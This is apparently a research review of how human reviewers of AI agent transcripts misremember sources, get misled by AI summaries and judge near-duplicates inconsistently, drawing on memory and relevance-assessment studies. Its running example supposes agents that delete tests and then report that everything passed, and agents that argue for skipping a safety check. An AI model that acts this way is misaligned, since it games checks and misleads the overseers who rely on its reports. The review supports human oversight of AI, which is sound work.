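Police officers have begun to review incident reports drafted by AI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, the AI system works from an officer's notes, an interview or body-camera recordings, and the officer must then review the draft. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) notes that studies have found no time savings, and that these drafts can introduce errors even when officers review them. An officer who was at the scene can check the draft against her own memory, but the draft may change that memory.

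In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, participants read an AI-generated report of the same incident, which was either accurate or contained false details. They then took memory tests and gave their impressions of what had happened. Those who read the faulty report remembered the incident less accurately. The faulty report also influenced how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

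The researchers tried two safeguards: having participants actively look for errors in the report, and having them watch body-camera footage of the incident. Both reduced the harm. The researchers describe the safeguards as "largely effective" in the journal article, but as "partial protection" in a May 2026 conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* Both descriptions imply that some of the harm remained.

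The safeguards probably work in different ways. Someone who looks for errors compares the report with what she remembers, so she can catch a false detail only if she still remembers the true one or if the detail is implausible. Watching footage lets her see the facts again. For a reviewer, the closest equivalent is reopening the transcript.

But even seeing the original may not fully protect people. In *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017), participants watched body-camera footage, read an officer's report containing misleading information, or did both. According to Discover's *Even with police body cam footage, witnesses can be misled*, false reports could change people's memory of the footage, making them recall things that never happened. The reports were presented as an officer's work, so the problem is older than AI drafting.

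Participants in Spearing and colleagues' experiment first learned about the incident from a text, much as transcript reviewers do. The main difference is that they read the accurate account first, a day before the faulty one, whereas a reviewer with a summary at the top of her screen reads the summary first and the transcript straight afterwards. She might notice a contradiction more easily with both in front of her. But the summary might also lead her to skim the passage that contradicts it, and then she would have no accurate memory for the summary to distort.

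### How large the effect can be

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, measured the effect with a film of a car accident. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the material was two nearly identical 25-second animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. To examine how often AI summaries go wrong, the researchers first asked ChatGPT and Gemini for factual, neutral summaries, and 19 of the 20 left out the collision.

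*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports a study in which 331 people were shown an accident and read a summary of it one or two days later. They answered correctly about the original event 83.6% of the time after an accurate summary and 44.8% of the time after a misleading one. They did equally badly whether they believed a person or an AI had written the summary, and those who were familiar with AI or trusted it less did no better.

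The fall of almost 39 percentage points is very large, but it compares people who read a false detail with people who read a true one. The harm a summary tool does in practice also depends on how often its summaries are wrong, so the figure doesn't mean that a tool would distort four in ten of a reviewer's memories. The poor summaries of a short animation are a weak guide to how well AI summarises a written transcript. The AI's most common serious mistake in the first part was an omission, whereas the misleading summaries in the second part contained false details. If a summary leaves out the deletion of a test, a reviewer might simply be less likely to look for it.

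It's also unclear how far people's memories changed. Someone who gives the wrong answer after a misleading summary may now believe that she saw the false detail in the film. Or she may never have noticed the correct detail, and have taken her answer from the summary because she had no other source. Or she may remember both versions and trust the summary more than her own memory. Only the first case is a source-monitoring error. In the second, she knows where her answer came from, and in the third, she is deferring to the summary, which is closer to over-trust.

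Researchers could separate these cases by asking people whether they had seen each detail in the film, read it in the summary, or both. If a reviewer thinks she read a claim in the transcript when it came only from the summary, she probably won't mark it as unchecked or look it up.

Knowing that an AI wrote a text does not seem to protect people's reasoning either. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, in which a misleading AI-generated article influenced people whether or not the researchers had told them that AI wrote it. Scimex's *How do we reduce the influence of AI misinformation?* adds that a disclaimer like those on real AI platforms made no difference. The experiments show that people can rely on a source they know is doubtful, but they measured reasoning rather than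 memory, so they don't show that participants forgot the source.

### Talking to an assistant about the output

Some reviewers question an assistant about a transcript instead of reading a fixed summary. The assistant could then mislead them through its questions as well as its answers. MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn’t just lie, it can make you believe it* describes an experiment in which people watched footage of an armed robbery and some then answered misleading questions. A chatbot interviewer could alter their testimony just by putting suggestions in its questions. The paper on such interviews, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), gives the main result in its title.

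The same research group later tested chatbots that slipped small pieces of misinformation into a conversation. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* reports that the 180 participants formed more false memories after talking to a misleading chatbot, and became less confident in their true ones. A reviewer who remembers a transcript correctly could similarly come to doubt her memory and drop a valid finding because the assistant failed to confirm it.

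The experiment tested memory only straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show whether the false memories lasted. The chatbot was also designed to mislead. A review assistant would normally mislead people by accident and less often, although one built on the same model as the agent under review might miss some of the same errors.

Accurate summaries can help memory. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared AI-generated summaries of historical events with expert blog posts in one experiment and with Wikipedia articles in another. In both, people who read the AI summaries scored higher on factual questions. Without summaries, reviewers could therefore know less about what the agents did.

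But a reviewer can know the facts better without knowing any better where they came from. A clear summary could work like the extra practice in Sanders and colleagues' word experiments, making her more confident about her sources without improving her memory of those sources.

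## Do reviewers mix up which output said what?

A reviewer may be certain that she saw a deleted test in a transcript, rather than in her notes or an AI summary, and still name the wrong transcript. The closest evidence on how often this happens comes from measurements of how similar AI outputs are, and from experiments in which people watch several similar videos and later match details to videos. This evidence suggests that reviewers who rely on memory will often make this mistake, and will mix up two runs of the same model more easily than runs of two different models.

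### How alike are AI outputs?

According to the source monitoring framework, people infer a source from the features they remember, so features that all the sources share don't help them tell the sources apart. AI outputs appear to share many features. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They then converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures roughly what a text is about. Comparing two embeddings gives a similarity score, close to 1 for texts that mean nearly the same and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

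In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues also found that, of the 1,250 answers 25 models gave to each request, the 50 most similar came from about eight different models on average.

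Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think this evidence is weaker than it looks. *Artificial Hivemind* used pairs of answers to different requests as its baseline, and these scored only 0.1 to 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ, as when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the original comparison suggested. The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. It would be one if the models' answers never overlapped, and about 22 if nothing distinguished the models.

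They also object that nobody collected answers from people, who have compared time to a river since ancient Greece. This matters for whether AI makes culture more uniform, but less to a reviewer, who has to tell the outputs in her batch apart however varied human answers would have been. Schaeffer and colleagues' own data suggest that this could be difficult. They collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, and 604 of the answers used a river. A reviewer who remembers only the river could hardly say which answer it came from. Remembering a glacier would help her more, because it appeared in only 22 answers.

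### Telling model A from model B

Similarity scores can also miss differences that are obvious to a reader. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, give the example of two explanations of the same mathematical term, one long, with headings and formulas, and the other short and plain. The pair scored 0.852, but readers rated it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity and 1 out of 5 for form.

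Qiu and colleagues therefore compared answers from 18 models in 25 ways, including wording, length and layout. For each measure, they calculated the average difference between two answers to the same request from one model (D_same), the average between two answers to the same request from different models (D_different), and the average between random pairs from the whole collection (D_random). They combined these into a single score:

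N = (D_random − D_different) / (D_random − D_same)

N is 1 when answers from two models are as alike as two answers from one model, and 0 when they are as different as random pairs. The table gives some of Qiu and colleagues' results.

| | Same model | Different models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Difference in length (characters) | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
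| Difference in wording (shared word sequences) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Only one answer uses headings | 8% | 40% | 51% | 0.242 |
| Only one opens with a stock phrase | 7% | 32% | 36% | 0.115 |
| Only one closes with a stock phrase | 10% | 30% | 33% | 0.101 |

The models wrote much the same things in different styles, so a reviewer who remembers only what a passage claimed has little evidence of which model wrote it. Remembering that the output opened with "Certainly!" or had headings helps somewhat, but two answers from different models still matched in their use of headings 60% of the time.

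In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) argue that each model has something like an idiolect, the linguist's term for one person's habits of expression. They compared essays that six models wrote in 2026 with essays that six models, mostly from 2024, had written from the same prompts. In the essays on health misinformation, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 contractions per million words, and GPT-5.4 Mini used about 1,200. At these rates, a 500-word answer would contain about 15 contractions from Claude Haiku and usually one or none from GPT-5.4 Mini. An attentive reader might notice that difference, but contractions would not help her tell Gemini 3 Flash from Qwen3 14B, because both would average about one per answer.

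These clues may be weaker in agent transcripts. Both teams studied essays and answers to open-ended requests, mostly from small or inexpensive models, and Qiu and colleagues removed formatting instructions from the requests. Two coding agents given the same reporting instructions could write more uniformly, and much of a transcript is commands and program output. A reviewer also has to notice a habit while reading and remember it the next day, whereas the researchers used programs to count it.

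### Telling two runs of one model apart

Style barely helps reviewers tell apart two runs of the same model. As a check on their method, Rudnicka and Juzek had an older model, Mistral 7B, write the health essays twice. They then charted all the models by how often they used 150 common words. The averages of the twelve models ranged from −11.3 to 10.8 on the main axis, while those of the two Mistral runs were 0.12 apart. Each run contained hundreds of essays, so any two single essays would differ more than this, but those differences arise by chance and a reviewer can't use them to tell which run an essay came from. To tell transcript 17 from transcript 41 when both come from model A, a reviewer has to remember what happened in them, such as the task, the files involved or a strange error.

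The problem may be growing. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from 2024 to 2026 in five model families. The variation among a single model's answers changed significantly on 22 measures, and on 17 of these the answers became more alike. The differences between models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them. If larger models are changing in the same way, reviewers will find it easier to tell which model wrote an output but harder to tell which of its runs produced it.

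People judge similarity quite consistently when both texts are on the screen. In a study by Qiu and colleagues, eight people rated 90 pairs of answers on a five-point scale, first for overall similarity and a day later for meaning and form separately. Some added pairs contained two identical answers, and these got the top score in 46 of 48 ratings. Each person also rated three pairs a second time, at least 12 pairs later and with the two answers swapped. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, the same rating for form in 18 and the same rating for meaning in 19, and no repeat rating differed from the first by more than one point. Different people agreed with each other less, especially about meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form.

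None of this tested memory. The raters could have marked a pair the same way twice without recognising it, and they always had both answers in front of them. But a reviewer who reads transcript 8 in the morning and transcript 52 in the afternoon sees only one at a time.

Three further pairs had the same layout but different content. The raters judged their meanings less alike than those of other low-similarity pairs, yet rated their overall similarity the same or slightly higher. Three pairs are too few to rely on, but software that shows every transcript in the same layout could also make transcripts seem more alike than they are.

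### Details that move between similar episodes

Psychologists call a series of similar experiences, such as weekly team meetings, a repeated event. *Adult memory for specific instances of a repeated event* (Dilevski, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) reviews 12 studies of how well adults remember the separate occasions. Adults often had difficulty saying what happened on one particular occasion (narrow accuracy), but they could remember details from across the series (broad accuracy). The studies varied too much to give a single error rate, and several factors seemed to matter, including the number of occasions and how distinctive they were.

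Time and place may not help much either. According to *Similarity is associated with where repeated-event memories fall on the semantic–episodic continuum*, people often remember where a repeated event took place, such as the field where they always had soccer practice, but are less specific about when. A reviewer reads every transcript on the same screen, so remembering the place is unlikely to help tell them apart.

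When people misremember one of several similar events, they may report a detail from another of those events or one that never occurred. Smołka and Rubínová (2026) counted these two errors separately in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*. They analysed answers from 298 native Polish speakers, most of them young adults, who imagined being undercover agents and watched four short videos of surveillance missions. The missions followed the same pattern, but details such as the location, spying device and meeting point changed. Participants then watched another agent's account of the first mission, which contained some false details, and answered questions about that mission.

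The other agent mentioned some details only vaguely, so her account could not have misled anyone about them. In a multiple-choice test, participants who had not been warned about errors in other people's reports got 58.5% of these details right. They chose a detail from one of the other three missions 31.5% of the time and an invented detail 10% of the time. Details from other missions therefore made up 76% of the errors. Random picks among the wrong options would have made that share 60%, because three of the five wrong options came from other missions.

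Participants attributed fewer details to the wrong mission when they answered in their own words than when they took the multiple-choice test. They got 37% right and gave a detail from another mission 11% of the time. The remaining answers were missing, vague or wrong in some other way. The multiple-choice test may have produced more mix-ups because participants saw familiar details from every mission and had to choose one.

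Sometimes the other agent attributed a detail from a later mission to the first mission. Participants who hadn't been warned then chose details from other missions about as often as before (33.5% of the time, compared with 31.5%), but half of these choices were now the detail the other agent had suggested. Similarly, an AI summary that mixes in something from another transcript might have more effect on which mistake a reviewer makes than on whether she makes one.

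Before the test, half of the participants read a warning that people's reports can contain mistakes and that they should rely on their own memory of the first mission. In the multiple-choice test, the warning reduced how often participants accepted an invented detail from the other agent's account, from 24.5% to 15.5%. It did not significantly change how often they moved details between missions, whether or not the other agent had suggested the move. This is not very surprising, since the warning didn't mention that they might confuse the missions. But it suggests that telling reviewers to distrust AI summaries will not stop them from mixing up the transcripts.

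Participants were also too confident in many of their answers, especially when their confidence was medium or high.

### Which of five witnesses said it

Smołka and Rubínová's participants knew which mission a question was about and had to recall the detail. A reviewer usually remembers a detail and has to identify the transcript it came from. Hanway and colleagues tested this second task in a study of simulated police interviewing, where participants identified the correct witness out of five only 40% to 43% of the time.

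The five accounts overlapped heavily. Each witness gave four details that were hers alone and mentioned the other sixteen in general terms. For instance, one said she had been to a nightclub called Clouds, while the other four said only that they had been to a nightclub. Hanway and colleagues suggest that this overlap may have contributed to the poor scores, as may the witnesses' similar age, sex and ethnicity. Coding transcripts can overlap similarly. All of the agents might mention the tests, while only one deletes a test.

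Participants got both the detail and the witness right for 34% to 38% of the questions. When they had the detail right, they named the right witness about 45% of the time. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. If participants guessed evenly among the five witnesses whenever they had forgotten the right one, they remembered the witness for a little under a third of the details they got right.

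Participants' sense of remembering was only a rough guide to whether they had the right source. When the averages that Hanway and colleagues report are combined, participants were right in about 59% of the cases where they said they remembered the witness, about 41% of those where they said they simply knew, and 28% of those where they said they were guessing.

### The exception in the wrong run

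Nobody has shown that these results hold for people who review AI output, so applying them to the reviewer with sixty transcripts is an inference. The tasks in her transcripts may differ from one another more than the four spy missions or the five accounts of one assault did, which would help her tell them apart, but she has far more sources and waits longer before she reports.

If her memory works as it does in these experiments, she will probably describe the common pattern well. She might correctly report that the agents usually ran the tests, fixed the code and then announced that everything passed, and it wouldn't matter which transcripts her examples came from. To report the deleted test properly, she needs to remember which transcript it was in. She may remember the deletion clearly because it was unusual, but if the rest of the transcript was ordinary, she has little to connect it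 to transcript 41 rather than transcript 17.

A correct general description could also make the mistake harder to catch. Colleagues who have read some of the transcripts will recognise the pattern in her report and may trust the rest. She might trust it more herself, since she remembers the batch well in most respects.

### Which verdicts suffer

Comparisons between models are less accurate when the reviewer makes them from memory. Suppose model A misbehaved in 6 of its 30 transcripts and model B in 12. The reviewer remembers all 18 cases, but remembers which model was responsible in only half of them. If she splits the rest evenly between the two models, she will on average attribute 7.5 cases to A and 10.5 to B. The total is still right, but the apparent difference between the models shrinks from six to three. When she guesses evenly, the difference shrinks by the share of sources she forgot.

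Uneven guessing can do more damage. If she already considers A careless and blames it for every case whose source she has forgotten, she will attribute 12 cases to A and 6 to B. This reverses the result, even though she remembers every act correctly.

The order in which she reads also affects the comparison. People who recall a series of similar episodes tend to move details to a neighbouring episode. In a randomly mixed batch, about half of a transcript's neighbours come from the other model, so many of these errors would attribute a detail to the wrong model. If she read all of A's transcripts before B's, most of the errors would be between transcripts from the same model. But she would be more tired when she read B's, which could also bias the comparison.

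Verdicts about a particular run are even more vulnerable to these mix-ups, because confusing two runs of the same model is enough to make them wrong. If a reviewer sees a test deleted in transcript 41 but attributes the deletion to transcript 17, a developer who opens transcript 17 will find the test intact and may dismiss a true finding, while nobody looks at transcript 41. A team that removes bad runs from its training data would discard a good run and keep the bad one.

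Source errors do much less harm to verdicts a reviewer records while each transcript is open. If she notes whether the agent deleted a test before she moves on, she can calculate the overall rate later without remembering which transcripts had deletions. Comparisons between models are safe too, provided the software stores the model's name with each verdict. A rate she estimates from memory at the end of the day is less reliable. Although attributing a case to the wrong transcript does not change the total, she may forget some cases or count one twice because she remembers it as part of two transcripts.

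Recording verdicts immediately doesn't prevent every mix-up. A reviewer with several transcripts open could enter a verdict for the wrong one, much as clinicians sometimes place an order for the wrong patient. Her comments may also refer to earlier outputs from memory. If she writes that an agent used "the same trick as transcript 17", her verdict on the current transcript may be correct, but she may have misremembered which earlier transcript contained the trick.

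## Do reviewers notice near-duplicates and judge them alike?

In the sixty-transcript example, transcripts 8 and 52 have almost the same wording, yet the reviewer passes one and fails the other. She could avoid this by noticing that she has read the text before, or by applying the same standard both times. Neither requires source memory, because it makes no difference which model wrote which transcript.

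Nobody appears to have tested how often reviewers of AI output notice near-duplicates. The best evidence on whether reviewers judge near-duplicates alike comes from search-engine research, in which professional assessors happened to judge many documents twice. Researchers later counted the duplicate pairs and found that the assessors had contradicted themselves on 15% to 24% of them, depending on the collection.

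### Matching, recognising and judging

People are very good at seeing that two texts match when both are on the screen, as Qiu and colleagues found with pairs of identical answers. Recognising a text from earlier in the day is harder, because the reviewer has to compare transcript 52 with her memory of transcript 8 and has no particular reason to suspect a match.

Matching verdicts are poor evidence that a reviewer noticed a duplicate, and conflicting verdicts don't prove that she missed it. A reviewer with a firm standard could fail both transcripts without realising that they were the same. If she did recognise transcript 52, she might repeat her mistaken verdict on transcript 8, or she might reconsider and decide that she was wrong to pass it.

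### Memory for gist and for wording

Psychologists distinguish memory for the gist of a text, or what it was about and claimed, from verbatim memory, or memory for its exact words. Verbatim memory usually fades much faster. In a 1967 experiment, Jacqueline Sachs played people short passages and then tested them on one sentence from each. The sentence was either unchanged, changed in meaning, or changed only in form, for example from active to passive. Listeners noticed both kinds of change when tested immediately. After another 80 syllables, or roughly half a minute of speech, they still usually noticed changes in meaning but did little better than chance on changes in form.

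A reviewer can go more slowly than Sachs's listeners could, and she may remember an odd phrase for days. Still, she will probably remember mostly the gist of transcript 8. Transcript 52 should then feel familiar, but so will every other transcript in which an agent fixes a similar bug. She needs to remember the wording to tell a near-copy from a run that is merely similar, and she has probably forgotten it.

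Researchers measure this kind of confusion with lures, which are new items that resemble the ones people studied. Someone who mistakes a lure for a studied item has probably remembered the gist but forgotten the details. In *The AI Memory Gap*, some of the new sentences worked much like lures because they concerned a problem that participants had worked on. Participants falsely remembered these more often than the other new sentences. A reviewer who often has such false alarms may learn to ignore the feeling of familiarity, even when a transcript really is a repeat.

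### A hidden check on professional assessors

Researchers compare search engines using test collections, each of which consists of a fixed set of documents, a list of topics to search for, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. Many of the best-known collections come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). In *Relatively Relevant*, Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin (2010) report that TREC's assessors are paid and that many are retired information analysts. One person judges all the documents for a topic and is told to consider each document independently of the others.

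Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, used near-duplicates to check how consistently people had judged documents in eight years of TREC data. The collections contained many near-duplicates because some websites had mirror copies and news agencies had re-sent or updated stories. The same person had judged both copies, so comparing the two judgements showed how consistent that person was.

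Scholer and colleagues counted two documents as duplicates if they scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard measure of shared vocabulary. They read samples to check the method, and in one web collection only 2 of 58 documents were not duplicates. They left out pairs in which the assessor had judged both copies irrelevant. TREC's files preserve the order in which assessors saw the documents, so the researchers could count the documents between the two copies. The table gives their results.

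| Collection | Same verdict | Conflicting verdicts | Share in conflict | Documents in between, same verdict | Documents in between, conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-1 to 3 (news) | 689 pairs | 120 pairs | 15% | 64 | 79 |
| TREC-6 (news) | 228 | 45 | 16% | 32 | 133 |
| TREC-7 and 8 (news) | 308 | 71 | 19% | 61 | 83 |
| wt10g (web) | 1,413 | 293 | 17% | 207 | 457 |
| gov2 (web) | 10,138 | 2,346 | 19% | 131 | 213 |

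For the two web collections, the table's figures combine partially and highly relevant documents into a single "relevant" grade. When all three grades were kept separate, conflicts rose to 19% in wt10g and 24% in gov2.

These assessors did much better than chance. They judged about 20% of the gov2 documents relevant, and if they had judged at random at that rate, 89% of the counted pairs would have conflicted. The conflict rate across all duplicates is also lower than the table's, because Scholer and colleagues left out the pairs that assessors had consistently judged irrelevant. But the pairs they counted matter most in reviewing. If "relevant" stands for "contains a fault", the table shows how often an assessor who flagged at least one copy failed to flag the other.

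Most conflicts were mild. In gov2, 72% were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant", and only 7% were between "not relevant" and "highly relevant". A reviewer is therefore more likely to contradict herself over a borderline shortcut than over a deleted test.

Conflicts were also much more common in some topics than in others. Among the web topics with at least ten duplicate pairs, about a quarter had significantly more conflicts than a random spread would produce. In the worst topic, assessors contradicted themselves on 79% of the pairs. Longer topic descriptions may help a little, but the evidence is weak. The first 100 topics had descriptions of about 60 words, compared with 20 to 30 in later years, and their conflict rate was 13%. Scholer and colleagues did not think the difference in conflict rates was large enough to attribute to the descriptions.

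### Distance, reminders and inertia

In every collection, conflicting pairs were further apart than agreeing ones. The gap was proportionally largest in TREC-6, where conflicting pairs were on average about four times as far apart as agreeing ones. The difference was not statistically significant in TREC-1 to 3 or in TREC-7 and 8. Distance is only a rough measure of time, since the files do not record when assessors took breaks.

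Assessors tended to judge two copies of a document alike when they saw more similar documents in between. Scholer and colleagues calculated what share of the documents between two copies resembled the first one. This share was higher for pairs judged alike in 59 web topics and higher for pairs judged differently in 31. They suggest that the similar documents reminded assessors of the earlier copy. If so, the reviewer would judge transcripts 8 and 52 more consistently if she read a few similar runs between them. But nobody arranged the documents to test this, and topics with many similar documents might simply be easier to judge.

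Assessors also tended to repeat their last verdict. After judging a gov2 document relevant, they judged the next one relevant 42% of the time, about twice their usual rate. This might be because relevant documents were next to each other in the collection, so Scholer and colleagues looked at duplicates, where the second verdict should match the first regardless of what came just before it. Assessors changed their verdict to "relevant" on 3% of second copies overall, but on 8% when they had just judged another document relevant. The corresponding increase for changes to "irrelevant" was smaller, from 10.6% to 13.5%. Similarly, a reviewer who has just failed transcript 51 might be slightly more likely to fail transcript 52.

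### Forgotten documents or changing standards

Sanderson and colleagues think that the assessors' idea of relevance changed as they worked. They argue that if the conflicts were random slips, the distance between copies would make no difference. This counts against random slips, but not against forgetting. An assessor who recognises a copy of a document she judged ten minutes ago can repeat her verdict, but if she has forgotten the document, she judges it afresh and, if it is borderline, may reach the opposite verdict without having changed her standard.

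The size of the conflicts doesn't settle the question either. In wt10g, copies with the most extreme conflict, "not relevant" and "highly relevant", were on average 221 documents apart, hardly more than the 207 for agreeing pairs, so these conflicts look like slips. Copies that an assessor had judged "not relevant" and "partially relevant" were 510 apart, as one would expect if either memory or standards had changed in the meantime. But in gov2, even the most extreme conflicts were farther apart than agreeing pairs, at 236 documents compared with 165.

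*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) offers a little evidence that annotators' standards change. Two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. Their new scores correlated with their own old ones at 0.58 and 0.42, but with each other's new scores at 0.68, so they may have converged on a new standard. However, the set included texts on which annotators had at first disagreed widely, so the original scores may have been unusually erratic.

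Showing the reviewer transcript 8 again would help if she had forgotten it, but a changing standard would affect every transcript she reads, including those with no duplicate. It could also distort a comparison between models if she reads most of one model's transcripts before the other's. Scholer and colleagues found a possible sign of this when they ranked search systems twice, once with the relevant documents judged early and once with those judged late. In TREC-8, only three systems made the top ten both times. However, the order of the documents partly followed their news source, which could also explain the difference.

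### Fewer conflicts when assessors searched

Other researchers had collected separate verdicts for the TREC-6 topics. Their assessors ran searches and judged the documents that came up, instead of working through a list in order of document number. They gave conflicting verdicts on 35 of 452 duplicate pairs (8%), compared with 16% for the original assessors. A search engine ranks documents by how well they match the query, so the copies probably appeared close together.

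The comparison is too loose to show that putting near-duplicates side by side halves the number of conflicts. Different people judged a different selection of documents, and Scholer and colleagues inferred that the copies were close together without measuring it. Trying several queries may also have given assessors a clearer idea of the topic, which would have made them more consistent wherever the copies appeared.

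Fewer conflicting verdicts on duplicates would not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misjudges one transcript in ten and judges each copy of a duplicate afresh. She will contradict herself on 18% of the pairs. If she instead recognises every duplicate and repeats her first verdict, she will never contradict herself, but one verdict in ten will still be wrong. She will also lose a useful warning, since reviewers can see from a conflict that one of the two verdicts needs another look. Teams that plant duplicates as a quality check rely on reviewers not recognising them.

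### People who search for duplicates

Sholto David, who checks published research for faked images, missed many duplicates even though, unlike the TREC assessors, he was looking for them. In 2023 he searched the whole back catalogue of the journal *Toxicology Reports* for images reused as if they showed different experiments, first by eye and then with software called ImageTwin. In *Lashing out at Toxicology Reports*, David (2023) reports that 715 papers contained the kind of image he was checking and 115 of them had an improper duplicate. He had missed 41 of those 115 (36%) when he screened by eye.

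The true miss rate could be lower than the figure suggests if David accepted some false matches, or higher if he and the software both overlooked some duplicates. Rittman, Tatarian and Gabrielson, in *PREreview of A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, point out that David did the visual screening himself and then checked the software's results. They recommend at least one extra person for the second step and ask for more discussion of false positives.

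A reviewer's task also differs from David's. Some of the images he was looking for had been rotated, cropped or altered, whereas AI transcripts aren't disguised in this way. Other images came from papers outside the journal, such as a liver slide from an earlier article by a different research group, which nobody could recognise without having seen that article. The reviewer has at least read both of her transcripts. But she isn't looking for duplicates, and two pages of similar text probably look more alike than two photographs do.

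Other people who check images also struggle to spot copies that are in different places. In *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) first inspected a sample of 80 articles by eye. They then switched to software for all 608, because visual checking took too long and duplicates in different articles were hard to spot. Such duplicates were the most common kind, affecting 133 articles, while 102 had an overlap within a single figure, where a reader could compare the images directly. The American Society for Microbiology has employed image specialists since 2013, but according to *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, its journals could not feasibly detect duplicates reliably until it tried Imagetwin. Neither publication measured how many duplicates people miss.

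### Duplicated code from AI agents

Code review is closer to the reviewer's work, but its evidence is indirect. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests by AI agents and by people. For each one, they found the new function that most resembled a function already in the project and scored the resemblance, with 1 meaning a perfect match. In crewAI, a project with 617 pull requests in the data, the average score was 0.29 for AI agents and 0.15 for people. Yet across 3,858 pull requests from many Python projects, reviewers' comments contained less anger and disgust when the work was by AI than when it was by people.

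Huang and colleagues conclude that reviewers overlook duplication in AI code because the code looks plausible. They may be right, but they did not check whether any reviewer had noticed a duplicate. They measured repetition in one project and reviewers' tone in many, and a reviewer can point out a duplicate politely. Much of the repeated code was also probably only loosely similar to the original, given the average of 0.29. If reviewers do miss these repeats, a likely reason is that they don't remember the original function, which is often in a file that isn't on the screen.

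### The same AI answer, rated twice

AI companies train models partly on human ratings of the models' responses, so researchers have begun to check whether people rate the same response the same way on different days. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people chose between pairs of AI responses, then repeated the choice three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. People were less consistent when they had called a response only slightly better, and the researchers left those judgements out when they tested models.

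*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 683 cases in PRISM, an existing collection of ratings of AI answers, in which one person rated answers to two nearly identical prompts. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these cases, or 20%. In 44 of the 136, both the prompt and the answer were identical. One person rated a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the remaining cases, some of the answers may have differed enough to justify the difference in scores.

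Ghafouri and colleagues selected those 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves on identical answers. They do suggest that forgetting is not always the main problem. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 reflected no real opinion, including the greeting. If the person rating the greeting had remembered the first score and repeated it, the ratings would have looked reliable but still not reflected a real opinion.

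Raters of other kinds of text contradict themselves about as often. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people label the same 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart, for qualities such as offensiveness. They gave the same label 74% of the time, and even the most consistent person did so only about 82% of the time. The researchers chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed on, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary ones. The paper also describes two earlier studies in which people became less consistent as the delay grew longer. This fits the TREC results and is more direct, because the two studies measured time rather than the number of documents in between.

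Many of these changes are between neighbouring categories, as they were at TREC. In *Misleading through Inconsistency*, Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber (2025) accidentally showed people 190 pairs of political statements more than once. When people changed their answer, they mostly changed which kind of inconsistency they saw, rather than whether they saw one.

An expert who rereads a text can divide it in much the same places but label the parts differently. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes a reader who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The reader had designed the labels and repeated the task at intervals of five weeks to ten months. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the boundaries scored between 0.47 and 0.73 and the labels between 0.17 and 0.29. This was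 one person interpreting ancient literature, where there may be no right answer. But a reviewer might also notice the same skipped check in transcripts 8 and 52, and call it a reasonable shortcut in the morning and a safety failure in the afternoon.

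## Do reviewers notice recycled reasoning, or count it as fresh evidence?

In the sixty-transcript example, eleven agents give the same argument for skipping a safety check in different words and on different tasks, so the reviewer has no repeated text to recognise. She could miss the repetition, or notice it and still feel surer of the argument than she should because eleven agents agree.

Nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers of AI output miss recycled reasoning or count it as fresh evidence. Laboratory studies of analogy suggest that people often miss a shared structure when the details differ. Studies of people reading articles and social media posts suggest that they often give repeated evidence too much weight, even when they know where it came from.

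### The general and the tumour

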